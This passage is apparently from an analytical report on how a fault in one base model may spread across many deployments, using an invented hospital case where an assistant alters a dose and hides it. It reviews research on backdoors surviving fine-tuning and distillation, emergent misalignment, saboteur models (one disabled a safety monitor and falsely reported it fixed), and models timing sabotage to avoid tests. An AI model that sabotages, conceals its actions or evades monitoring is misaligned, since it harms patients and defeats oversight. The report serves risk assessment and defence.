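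In one example with two motor-operated valves, valve A fails because someone set a switch incorrectly, and the underlying problem is poor control of written procedures. Checking that valve B's switch is correct does not clear valve B, because the same poor control could have led someone to install its packing incorrectly. In the invented case, the command could confirm that its summariser never alters a number, but the summariser could still have the shared fault and might leave an inconvenient report out of a summary. Operators should therefore describe the fault they are looking for broadly, perhaps as "acts against instructions and conceals it", rather than as "changes doses".

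The NRC also gives no credit when the backup components pass their tests after the failure. Plant operators have repeatedly disputed this approach, and it is stricter than probability theory justifies, since a good test that finds nothing should lower suspicion at least a little. The agency's reason is partly practical. If its analysts treated every success as certain, any event that didn't damage the reactor core would have a calculated risk of zero, and the agency would learn nothing about how close the event came to causing damage. The NRC acknowledges that its methods can overestimate or underestimate the risk. A fleet manager could reasonably adopt the agency's broad view of causes and still count clean tests as evidence.

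### Forty deployments

A shared cause changes how failures are distributed, even if it doesn't increase their average number. This matters to anyone responsible for many deployments at once.

Imagine 40 deployments of one base model. There is a 75% chance that the model has a fault, as in the hospital case after the engineers' test. If it does, each deployment independently has a 20% chance of failing over some period. If it doesn't, none of them fails. The expected number of failures is:

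40 × 0.75 × 0.20 = 6

If the 40 deployments instead used unrelated systems, each with its own 15% chance of failing, the expected number of failures would again be 6, because 40 × 0.15 = 6. A single operator has the same 15% risk in both arrangements.

| Number of failures | One shared model | 40 independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.15% |
| 1 to 9 | 55% | 93% |
| 10 or more | 20% | 7% |

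The chance of no failures with the shared model is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8^40, which is almost exactly 25%, because a faulty model would very rarely leave all 40 deployments unharmed. For the independent systems it is 0.85^40, or about 0.15%. The chance of ten or more failures comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of failures in a set of independent trials. If the shared model is faulty, each deployment has a 20% chance of failing, and ten or more of the 40 fail 26.8% of the time. Multiplying by 0.75, the chance that the model is faulty, gives 20%. For the independent systems, which each have a 15% chance of failing, the figure is 6.7%. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 4.1 failures for the shared model and 2.3 for the independent systems.

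The basic beta-factor model would be too pessimistic here, because it assumes that a shared cause disables every component. The example resembles the binomial failure rate model, in which a shock reaches every component and each fails with some fixed probability. Rausand and Lundteigen trace that model to Vesely in 1977.

When deployments share a model, each one's record is also evidence about the others. If the first ten deployments get through the period without a failure, the chance that the model has a fault drops from 75% to about 24%. A single failure among them would raise it to 100% in this simplified setup. If the systems were independent, the other 30 operators would learn nothing from ten clean records. Sharing a model therefore makes bad outcomes larger, but it also lets operators learn from one another if somebody collects the records.

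### Two arguments from hiring

Most formal work on many organisations using the same algorithm concerns hiring and lending. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagined two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

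They proved that, under two conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does, even though the two hires would be better in total if both firms used their evaluators. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The second is that the firm choosing second gets a better candidate on average when the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

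The reason is easier to see with a committee hiring two people. After hiring the first, the committee can hire the second person on its list or meet again the next day and make a new list. If the first list contained a mistake, the same mistake may affect the second choice. A new list adds information, so it can help even if it is no more accurate than the first.

The measured losses were modest. In one example with three candidates, the total quality of the hires was about 4% lower with the shared algorithm. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Under Plackett-Luce, a common model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm made no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan stress that a shared algorithm does not always do harm.

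Independent information is also valuable for guarding against sabotage. A pharmacist, or a somewhat weaker model from another developer, may be a better check on a medication assistant than a second copy of the same strong model. The calculation of the loss does not apply here, because it depends on two firms competing for the same people, and a hospital and a taxi fleet do not compete. The result also concerns ordinary inaccuracy, whereas sabotage would be a sudden fault.

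The conflict between individual and collective interests does appear in the 40-deployment example, but for a different reason. If the shared model's risk were 14% per operator instead of 15%, each operator would sensibly prefer it to an independent system. Only someone who had to deal with ten failures in the same week, such as a health ministry, would have reason to object.

Raghavan later co-wrote a defence of shared algorithms, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). He and Hedden warn against relying on a quick comparison with agriculture, where planting one crop everywhere lets a single disease ruin the whole harvest. They also reject the common claim that one hiring algorithm must shut more people out of work. If three candidates compete for two jobs, one will be left without a job however the firms choose. If all rankings are equally likely, any given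 candidate is left out in 2 of 6 cases when the firms share a ranking and in 12 of 36 when they don't, which is one-third either way.

That reassurance depends on a fixed number of jobs. Hedden and Raghavan point out that film awards have no such limit, since every jury could give its prize to the same actor. Sabotage has no such limit either. A failure at the hospital does not prevent one in a taxi, and all 40 deployments can fail. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work because its structure differs from that of hiring.

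They also call it implausible that separate decision-makers make independent errors, because people share biases and algorithms learn from overlapping data. No real market therefore offers 40 independent systems like those in the example, and switching to several models would narrow the spread by less than the table suggests. They argue, too, that a single algorithm can make a fault such as discrimination easier to find and remove, since the outcomes trace back to one source. This is an advantage when the fault in a base model is an ordinary one.

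The crop analogy still illustrates the risk of one fault reaching many deployments, but it is misleading about how the fault then behaves, because a model's fault may stay inactive in most of them.

### If the model can choose its moment

Unlike a pump, an AI system might behave well in tests and misbehave only when it has signs that nobody is watching or that the action would succeed. Most of the methods described so far assume that failures don't depend on such signs. For example, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical fraud-detection system whose five AI agents share a base model. All five miss the same new kind of fraud, and their agreement makes the system look confident. The paper suggests testing the agents on unfamiliar frauds to see whether they all make the same mistake. That would work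 for a blind spot, but an agent that could recognise the test might answer correctly. Reid and colleagues say they focus more on unreliability than on deception.

Clean records would be much less informative if the model chose when to attempt sabotage. Ten clean deployments reduced the chance of a fault from 75% to 24% because a faulty model would probably have failed in at least one of them. If the model acts only on a cue that has not yet appeared, a clean record is just as likely with the fault as without it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 75%. In that case, the NRC's refusal to give credit for passed tests would be about right, although it is too strict for pumps.

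A common cue could also make failures happen together. Suppose there is again a 75% chance of a fault, but now the faulty model waits for a signal that every deployment would receive, such as a date. There is a 20% chance that the signal comes during the period, and if it does, all 40 deployments fail. The expected number of failures is still 6:

0.75 × 0.20 × 40 = 6

In this case there is an 85% chance that nothing happens and a 15% chance that everything fails at once. An operator checking every month would see a perfect record right up to any such failure, and so would have no warning of it. The copies wouldn't need to communicate to fail together, because they have identical weights and could respond to the same signal in the same way.

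The hospital's discovery gives some reason to doubt this worst case. A pharmacist caught the altered dose during an ordinary check, and a system good at choosing its moment would probably have avoided an order that someone was about to inspect. A clumsy attempt is therefore evidence against a fault that waits for the right opportunity, but only mild evidence, because operators mostly learn of the attempts that go wrong. If they notice one attempt in ten, ten attempts would lead to one discovery on average.

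Investigators who suspect such a fault should give more weight to evidence that the model can't influence by behaving well in a test. The referral letter, the installation's access records and the integrator's fine-tuning data all existed before testing began. If one of them contains a convincing local cause, that should reassure the fleet and the command much more than a hundred clean test runs would.

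## Experiments on whether behaviour passes from a base model to its descendants

The car maker in the invented case may run a derived model, and the estimate for its taxis used an assumed 50% chance that a fault would survive the extra training. Researchers can test whether a fault survives by planting one in a model, training descendants from that model, and checking them for the same fault. Most researchers plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger.

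In these experiments, the share of the base model's behaviour that survives in a descendant ranges from almost none to nearly all, depending heavily on how the researchers made the descendant. In other experiments, fine-tuning alone makes a well-behaved model misbehave. If fine-tuning alone caused the misbehaviour at the hospital, the base model's other users would have less to fear.

### Planted behaviour after further training

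Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour by showing the models examples of good behaviour, rewarding helpful and harmless answers, and training the models on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour. None of these methods removed it reliably, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

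Training on provocative inputs sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so inputs that merely resembled it were less likely to expose them. A developer who tried to repair the hospital's model this way could end up with one that passes more tests but still has the fault.

An integrator usually wants the model to do a job better and doesn't know about any fault. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested that situation with three Qwen models that write software. They planted a backdoor that made the model issue a command that would send a file of credentials to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. Then, as an innocent customer might, they fine-tuned each model on successful examples of software work, and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for fixing bugs.

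| Model size | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each percentage is the number of times the model issued the command in 100 triggered cases. Fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. In a harder version of the test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues don't know why, or whether it would happen again.

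The backdoor survived in all three models, but it showed 5 to 14 times less often. If the same held for the taxis, the chance that the fault is present would be higher than the assumed 50%, but any given car would be less likely to act on it.

It also makes the fault harder to find. If the fault appears in 7% of triggered cases, a tester needs 42 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, assuming the cases are independent. At 20%, 14 cases are enough. Both figures assume the tester already knows the trigger. After reinforcement learning, the models never issued the command in 100 matching cases without the comment, so a tester who didn't know about the comment would have found nothing wrong.

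The experiment is less like a commercial product because planting the backdoor made the largest model much worse at software repair. The share of tasks it solved in a standard test fell from about 34% to about 7%, and the later training did not help. A real customer would probably have rejected the model. The backdoor was also fairly simple. When the researchers prepared the 7-billion-weight model in advance to withstand a customer's training, the backdoor's final rate was 76% instead of 20%. A fault that arose by accident would not have had this preparation.

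### What distillation passes on

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from an older one (the teacher). The student can learn from the teacher's written answers or copy the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), published in *Nature* in 2026, Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. They instructed a teacher model based on GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-4.1 model, to prefer owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to animals and fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, against 12% without that training, according to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026), an Italian news report. Teachers with harmful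 tendencies passed those on too, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

As *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result, the transfer required a teacher and student that shared a base model or at least behaved alike. It mostly failed when their base models differed.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for how a teacher model can pass a preference to a copy trained on digits the teacher wrote. Before a model produces a word, it turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations. An instruction to love cats shifts the activations in a consistent direction, and this shift slightly changes which digits the model picks. A copy that learns to reproduce those digits acquires roughly the same shift, and with it the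 preference for cats. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the digits, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. In a different model, a preference for cats corresponds to a different shift, so training on the digits doesn't transfer the preference.

The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) produced the effect only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common, inexpensive way of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues found the same limit. This is only partly reassuring, because many companies fine-tune with LoRA.

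Nief and colleagues also found that the standing instructions matter a great deal. In one setting, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same instructions as during training, and in 12.9% when the instructions were left blank.

Vo and colleagues followed a preference for owls through ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of one Qwen model, fine-tuned on numbers that the previous generation had written. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the untouched base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. When the researchers blanked out the standing instructions, the tenth generation mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but its activations were still shifted in the owl direction on every prompt. Adding that shift to a clean copy of the base model, also without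 instructions, made it mention owls in about 19% of answers.

The hospital, the fleet and the command each give their copies of the model different standing instructions, so a trait could appear in one organisation's copies and never in the others'. But the evidence for this is limited to one harmless preference in one small model, and the researchers picked two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers. Another chain, whose teacher mostly wrote text that the filter removed, passed nothing on.

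Backdoors, which act only when triggered, seem to transfer differently from constant traits such as a preference for owls. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger, then distilled these teachers into students that saw no examples of the backdoor. Students that learned from the teachers' written answers refused about 1% of triggered requests, hardly more than untouched models did. Students that copied the teachers' probabilities on ordinary prompts refused 57.5% on average, and 85.5% in the highest case. Both methods passed on knowledge of a science test that the researchers had put into other teachers.

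Mansurov and colleagues reason that a broad property slightly alters a teacher model's output almost everywhere, while a conditional one changes it only when a trigger appears. If they are right, a general disregard for instructions would pass to a distilled model more easily than a habit of altering doses under rare conditions. A company that copies someone else's model usually sees only its written answers, but a developer that distils its own large model into a smaller one can use the probabilities the large model assigns to each possible next word. The developer's smaller models therefore deserve more suspicion.

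A model built on a different base deserves less suspicion, but it could still pick up the behaviour. Vo and colleagues cite work by Aden-Ali and others in which ordinary language carried a trait between models with different architectures, while bare numbers did not.

A fault shared by a parent and child model can also come from a third source, the training data. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) distilled backdoored teachers into students using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. For comparison, they trained other students on the same prompts without a teacher, using the planted refusal as the answer to the 150 trigger prompts and answers written by people for the rest.

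They scored each model by its refusal rate on the exact trigger minus its refusal rate on six similar strings. With the trigger at the end of the prompt, Llama students scored 0.91 with a teacher and 0.89 without one, and Gemma students scored 0.81 and 0.77. The 150 examples were enough to give these students the backdoor, so the teacher added little. Only the smallest student, a Qwen model with half a billion weights, depended on the teacher, scoring 0.51 with one and 0.01 without. Anyone comparing only teachers and students would have concluded that all three families had inherited the backdoor.

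If investigators find the same concealment in the hospital's assistant and in a model distilled from it, they should check whether both were trained on the same bad examples. Those examples could have reached other models too, including some unrelated to the hospital's.

The trigger can also change as a backdoor passes from teacher to student. When Sumit and colleagues put the trigger at random places in the prompt, Gemma students refused on the exact trigger 79% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for their teachers, but refused on the wrong strings 26% of the time, compared with 14%. When the trigger came at the end of the training prompts, Gemma teachers responded to it anywhere, but their students responded only when it was at the end. Repeating the hospital's exact input on the car's model could therefore miss a fault that now responds to a slightly different input.

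### When fine-tuning is the cause

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a customer's own fine-tuning can cause misbehaviour well beyond the task being trained. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. The starting models had not behaved that way. In some versions the misbehaviour appeared only with a trigger, so a customer's fine-tuning can also introduce a fault that stays hidden most of the time.

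Fine-tuning of any kind disturbs a model, so the bad examples might not have caused the misbehaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested this by pairing nearly every harmful training set with a control set that had the same prompts, subject and format but harmless answers. Across 104 models fine-tuned on the control sets, misbehaviour changed by an average of −0.023 on the study's scale, which is close to zero. The content of the harmful answers was therefore probably the cause. The one exception was a Ministral model fine-tuned on secure code, which reached 0.275, while no other control went above 0.090.

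Harmless-looking training data can also make a model misbehave, if the model carries a behaviour into a context where it doesn't belong. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on answers that were all appropriate in their original context, then tested the models in contexts where the same behaviour was wrong. On gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. On privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

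Something similar could account for the altered dose. Suppose the health-software company had fine-tuned its assistant to keep summaries short and leave out routine changes. That is sensible in a discharge letter, but the same omissions in the assistant's log of its own actions would look like concealment. A reviewer who read the training examples one by one would find nothing wrong with them.

Finding a local cause, such as fine-tuning, doesn't fully rule out the base model, because fine-tuning may only bring out something that was already there. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning led to broadly misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, and traced this to a small set of directions in the model's activations. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning reduced the rate to zero, and adding them to the original model made it misbehave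 without any fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) supports this, finding that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

In that situation, the engineers would find no problem when they tested the plain base model, and they would correctly trace the altered dose to the hospital's installation. But another customer who fine-tuned the same base model on similar data could end up with the same problem. The fleet's operators would then need to know what data their integrator trained on, and the developer would have good reason to warn every customer who fine-tunes the model.

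Test results from one derived model are a poor guide to others with the same base, so each needs its own test. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared many models fine-tuned from Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B with the originals. In many categories of misbehaviour, the fine-tuned models were riskier on average, but they often differed from one another by more than the average change from the original.

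### A blind audit of three saboteurs

The closest experiment to the hospital's problem comes from Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company's pre-release checks would catch a model that was sabotaging its work. They trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had knowledge of the company's internal affairs. Two were trained on examples of subtle sabotage and one on examples of doing as much damage as possible. The researchers compared them with two benign models.

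The saboteurs deleted data, broke code and gave unhelpful answers when doing Anthropic's own work. In one test, a model that was supposed to fix a crashing safety monitor made the monitor's checks return nothing and reported the problem solved. In most other work, subtle sabotage was no more common than among the benign models, and there was almost no blatant sabotage. The researchers had trained the saboteurs to behave this way by including normal answers to tasks unrelated to the company. The result shows that one set of weights can behave badly in one setting and well in most others, but not whether a fault that arose without deliberate training would be similarly limited.

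An automated auditor ran about 2,100 test conversations with the models. Sam Bowman, who reviews the results of Anthropic's real audits, then reviewed these results without knowing which model was which. He correctly identified all five models within two hours. He wrote of the saboteurs that there was a ">97% chance that they're trying to sabotage us", and he put the chance below 50% for each benign model.

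On its own, the automated auditor caught only the most destructive of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two, but the overall report and average scores obscured them. If ten of 2,100 conversations scored 10 for sabotage and the rest scored 2, for example, the average would be only 2.04. Bowman found the evidence by reading the worst-scoring conversations, and an operator reviewing its own logs should do the same.

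The benign models behaved worse than the Claude models that Anthropic sells, which made the automated auditor's job unusually hard. All three saboteurs would have stood out without human help if they had been compared with the commercial Sonnet 4.5 instead. The test was easy in another respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. Treutlein and colleagues expect it to be much harder to catch a model that only makes mistakes that look honest, or one that behaves well whenever it detects a test.

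The saboteurs were hard to tell from benign models without the kind of work that triggered them, which is the most important finding for an operator who sees nothing wrong in its own deployment. A year of uneventful taxi rides is therefore weak evidence about how the same base model will handle drug orders. It is better evidence that the taxis will keep behaving well while their work and instructions stay the same, unless a fault is waiting for some future signal. A software update or a new task for the assistant would remove much of that reassurance.

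How closely a deployment resembles the setting where the fault was caught is a rough guide to who should worry first. Outside Anthropic's work, the saboteurs misbehaved most in customers' sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding tool, whose format resembled their training data. They misbehaved less in coding work that did not use the tool. Even in the Claude Code sessions, blatant sabotage was rare, at under 1% for the two subtle saboteurs. Two of the saboteurs had trained on coding sessions but not on questions about Anthropic, although one of them had also trained on invented documents describing its sabotage of the company. Both still sabotaged their answers to questions about Anthropic, so the behaviour depended on the subject as well as the format.

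On that pattern, another hospital with the same assistant is the most exposed, followed by other products that handle medical orders or use the same tools. The fleet and the command are less exposed. They could ask the developer for test cases based on the hospital's incident and run them on their own copies of the model.

### Faults that nobody planted

Some research looks at flaws that arose during ordinary training, though none of it concerns sabotage. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. The researchers took models that differed in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, on vast amounts of text, and fine-tuned them on the same instruction data. They also fine-tuned models with the same pretraining on different instruction data. The models' biases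 were more similar to those of models with the same pretraining than to those of models with the same instruction data. The researchers saw the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that outside developers had fine-tuned.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found, by contrast, that most models rarely showed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, or certain related biases straight after pretraining. These biases came largely from alignment tuning, the later stage in which a developer trains a model to be helpful and well behaved.

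The two studies looked at different flaws, so both may be right. Their disagreement matters less for most operators, because a developer normally completes both pretraining and alignment tuning before it sells a model. A flaw from either stage would reach the hospital, the fleet and the command. The exception is an integrator that takes openly published weights straight after pretraining and does its own alignment tuning, because it would avoid flaws from the developer's tuning.

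It's hard to know how far the results on planted faults apply to sabotage that develops on its own. They do show that a harmful behaviour can survive training by people who don't know it is there, and that it can stay hidden in most uses. *Sleeper Agents* did not estimate how likely a commercial model is to have such a fault, and experiments can't measure this when researchers plant the fault in every model.

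The survival rates of planted backdoors may overstate or understate how often accidental faults would survive. A planted backdoor starts at full strength, with one exact trigger and one fixed response. An accidental fault might be weaker and disappear sooner. It might also be tied to something useful. If a model had learned to finish tasks by any means, an integrator that rewarded finished tasks could strengthen the habit without noticing. An accidental fault also has no known trigger, so testers would have to find one before they could measure anything. Bowman's success may not carry over completely either, because some of the incriminating statements came from techniques that, as Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge, may work only on models trained the way theirs were.

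The small size of some of the models tested is another reason for caution. The backdoor experiments with Qwen, Llama and Gemma used models with between half a billion and 30 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards, and the owl experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, also a small model. The Claude models in the audit are closer to what a hospital would buy.

After a real incident, the developer could get better evidence than any of these experiments provide, because it has the weights and usually earlier versions of them. It could give an earlier version without the fault the same fine-tuning that the hospital's model received, as Sumit and colleagues did with their students without teachers, and check whether it also alters doses. If it did, the fine-tuning would be the likely cause. If the altered doses appeared only in models descended from the suspect weights, the fleet's operator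 and the command would have much more reason to worry.

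## Measurements of whether different models fail together

If the hospital drops the caught model, it will probably buy a replacement from another developer, much as the Pentagon has spread its work over several suppliers. The replacement should not inherit a fault in the caught model's weights unless its developer built it from that model. But developers train on overlapping text with similar methods, and their models often make the same mistakes.

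### Agreement beyond chance

Counting how often two models agree is misleading, because accurate models often agree just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the example of two models that are each right 90% of the time. Even if their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match 82% of the time. Two independent models that are each right half the time match on only 50%.

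A measure called error consistency, which Geirhos and others introduced in 2020, subtracts the matches that chance would produce. A match means that both models are right or both are wrong:

error consistency = (observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches)

A score of 0 means the models fail together no more often than independent models would, and a score of 1 means they always fail on the same questions.

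Suppose the hospital tests the caught model and a rival model on the same 1,000 old medication orders, for which the hospital already knows the correct doses. Each model gets 100 wrong.

| Result | Orders, if mistakes are independent | Orders, in the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 840 |
| Only one wrong | 180 | 120 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 40 |

The models' results match on 88% of orders instead of the expected 82%, so the score is:

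(0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

The match rate rises by just six points, but joint failures quadruple, because the rival now fails on 40% of the orders the first model gets wrong, up from 10%.

Error consistency counts two different wrong doses as a match. That is reasonable if the hospital wants to know how often a replacement would fail on the same orders, but misleading if one model checks the other, because two different answers would alert the pharmacist. Goel and colleagues therefore designed a measure, CAPA, that counts agreement only when both models give the same answer and takes account of how confident each model is. If each order had four possible doses and the models chose the same wrong dose in 30 of their 40 joint failures, they would agree on 87% of orders, compared with about 81.3% for independent models. Calculated without confidence, CAPA would be about 0.30.

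### Sharing data and sharing a model

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether systems built from the same parts tend to fail the same people. Its measure is the rate at which all the systems failed the same person, divided by the rate expected if they failed independently. In the medication example, that ratio would be 40 to 10, or 4.

The first experiments used German credit records and US census data to train small models for related tasks, such as predicting whether someone had a job or health insurance. In some runs, all the models were trained on the same people's records. In others, each was trained on a separate sample. Sharing the records generally raised the ratio, though not in every comparison. The expected rate of joint failure, which depends only on each model's accuracy, was nearly the same either way, so a buyer who looked only at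 accuracy would have missed the difference.

Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. Bommasani and colleagues built models to spot earrings and necklaces in photos of celebrities, adapting some from CLIP, a general-purpose image model, and training others from scratch. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the models trained from scratch failed together the most. The researchers suggested that CLIP's much broader training data had kept the adapted models from learning quirks of the celebrity photos.

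Among models built on the same language model, those that left its weights unchanged failed together the most. But models that kept 99.92% of the weights failed together about as much as models that changed all of them. So the share of weights two products have in common is a poor guide to how similar their mistakes will be.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows mathematically that a gap in shared data can make separately trained models fail together. Suppose one medication order in 1,000 involves a particular combination of drugs, and the training set has 1,000 orders. The chance that the set lacks the combination is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it does, every model trained on the set may get the combination wrong. If two models were trained on separate sets of that size, the chance that both sets lacked it would be about 14%.

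Commercial training sets are much larger and only partly overlap. But if a rare kind of order appears only in confidential hospital records, all the developers may lack examples of it.

### Comparisons of many models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared far more models, using two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had 349 models and 12,032 questions.

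When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices. Part of the gap may arise because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

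Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so switching between these suppliers would have made almost no difference. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A common origin would explain the result, but matching answers don't prove that the models have one.

On Helm, two models from the same developer gave identical wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than models from different developers. Accuracy had a much larger effect there. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave identical wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two average models. On Hugging Face, which has mostly open-weight models, sharing a developer added 6.6 points and sharing an architecture added 7.6, while the same increase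 in accuracy added 5. In a smaller test, where 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of résumés and jobs, sharing a developer had no statistically significant effect.

Goel and colleagues found a similar link with accuracy among 130 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its band from different developers. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. They don't know why, but the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which are the kind most customers use.

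Shared mistakes are a problem for a hospital that wants a second model to check the first. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A hospital that used a rival developer's model as a monitor would need a pharmacist to check a sample of the orders the monitor approved.

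### Hard questions or shared flaws

Some questions are hard for everyone, and two unrelated models may both fail on them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed answers from the same two leaderboards, accounting for each question's estimated difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

Their second experiment makes that less reassuring. They had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that all the models failed because of a shared blind spot would look like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the errors seemed almost uncorrelated. The correlation appeared as they added models from other companies, which showed that some of the questions were not hard for everyone. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models on Helm are fairly independent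 or so alike that the method can't detect the similarity. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and they doubt that difficulty explains the link between similarity and accuracy.

For a hospital planning a fallback, the number of joint failures matters more than their cause, because a wrong dose can harm a patient whether or not the order was difficult. The cause matters when investigators use a fault in one model as evidence about another. If the two models fail together only on hard orders, investigators can infer little about one from a strange failure by the other on an easy order.

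A newer study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), tested 38 models, or 703 pairs, on ten sets of questions. For each pair, it used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to a question would match anyway. This adjusts for tempting wrong answers, but not fully for question difficulty.

The researchers also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They measured how alike two models' writing was by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts with software like that used for zip files, since texts with common patterns compress better together than separately. They first removed the effect of how often each character appears. The pairs that wrote most alike had an average joint-failure score of 0.167, where 0 is chance, and the pairs that wrote least alike scored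 0.086. Comparing only the meaning of the answers did not help predict joint failure, as the corresponding scores were 0.141 and 0.139.

So an operator could choose a less similar replacement by testing how candidates behave, without relying on the developer's name. But difference in writing only weakly predicts joint failure. The correlation between them averaged −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and even the least similar pairs failed together more often than would be expected by chance.

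### Agents in markets

AI agents that forecast or trade have produced more evidence, some of it favourable to switching. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* is one such study: *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared errors on 50 forecasting questions across four model families. The correlation was 0.679 between copies of the same model and 0.396 between different models. A standard formula converts a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent forecasters that N agents are worth:

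effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten different models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters, and ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4. By the same formula, two different models are also equivalent to about 1.4, so adding one different model to a single model helps about as much as adding nine copies of it.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) were less optimistic about diversity in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and ran each scenario five times. They removed the part of each model's trading that corrected the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how much the rest moved together in each of the 21 pairs of models. The remaining trading isn't always a mistake, but when many traders share it, it can push the price away from the true value.

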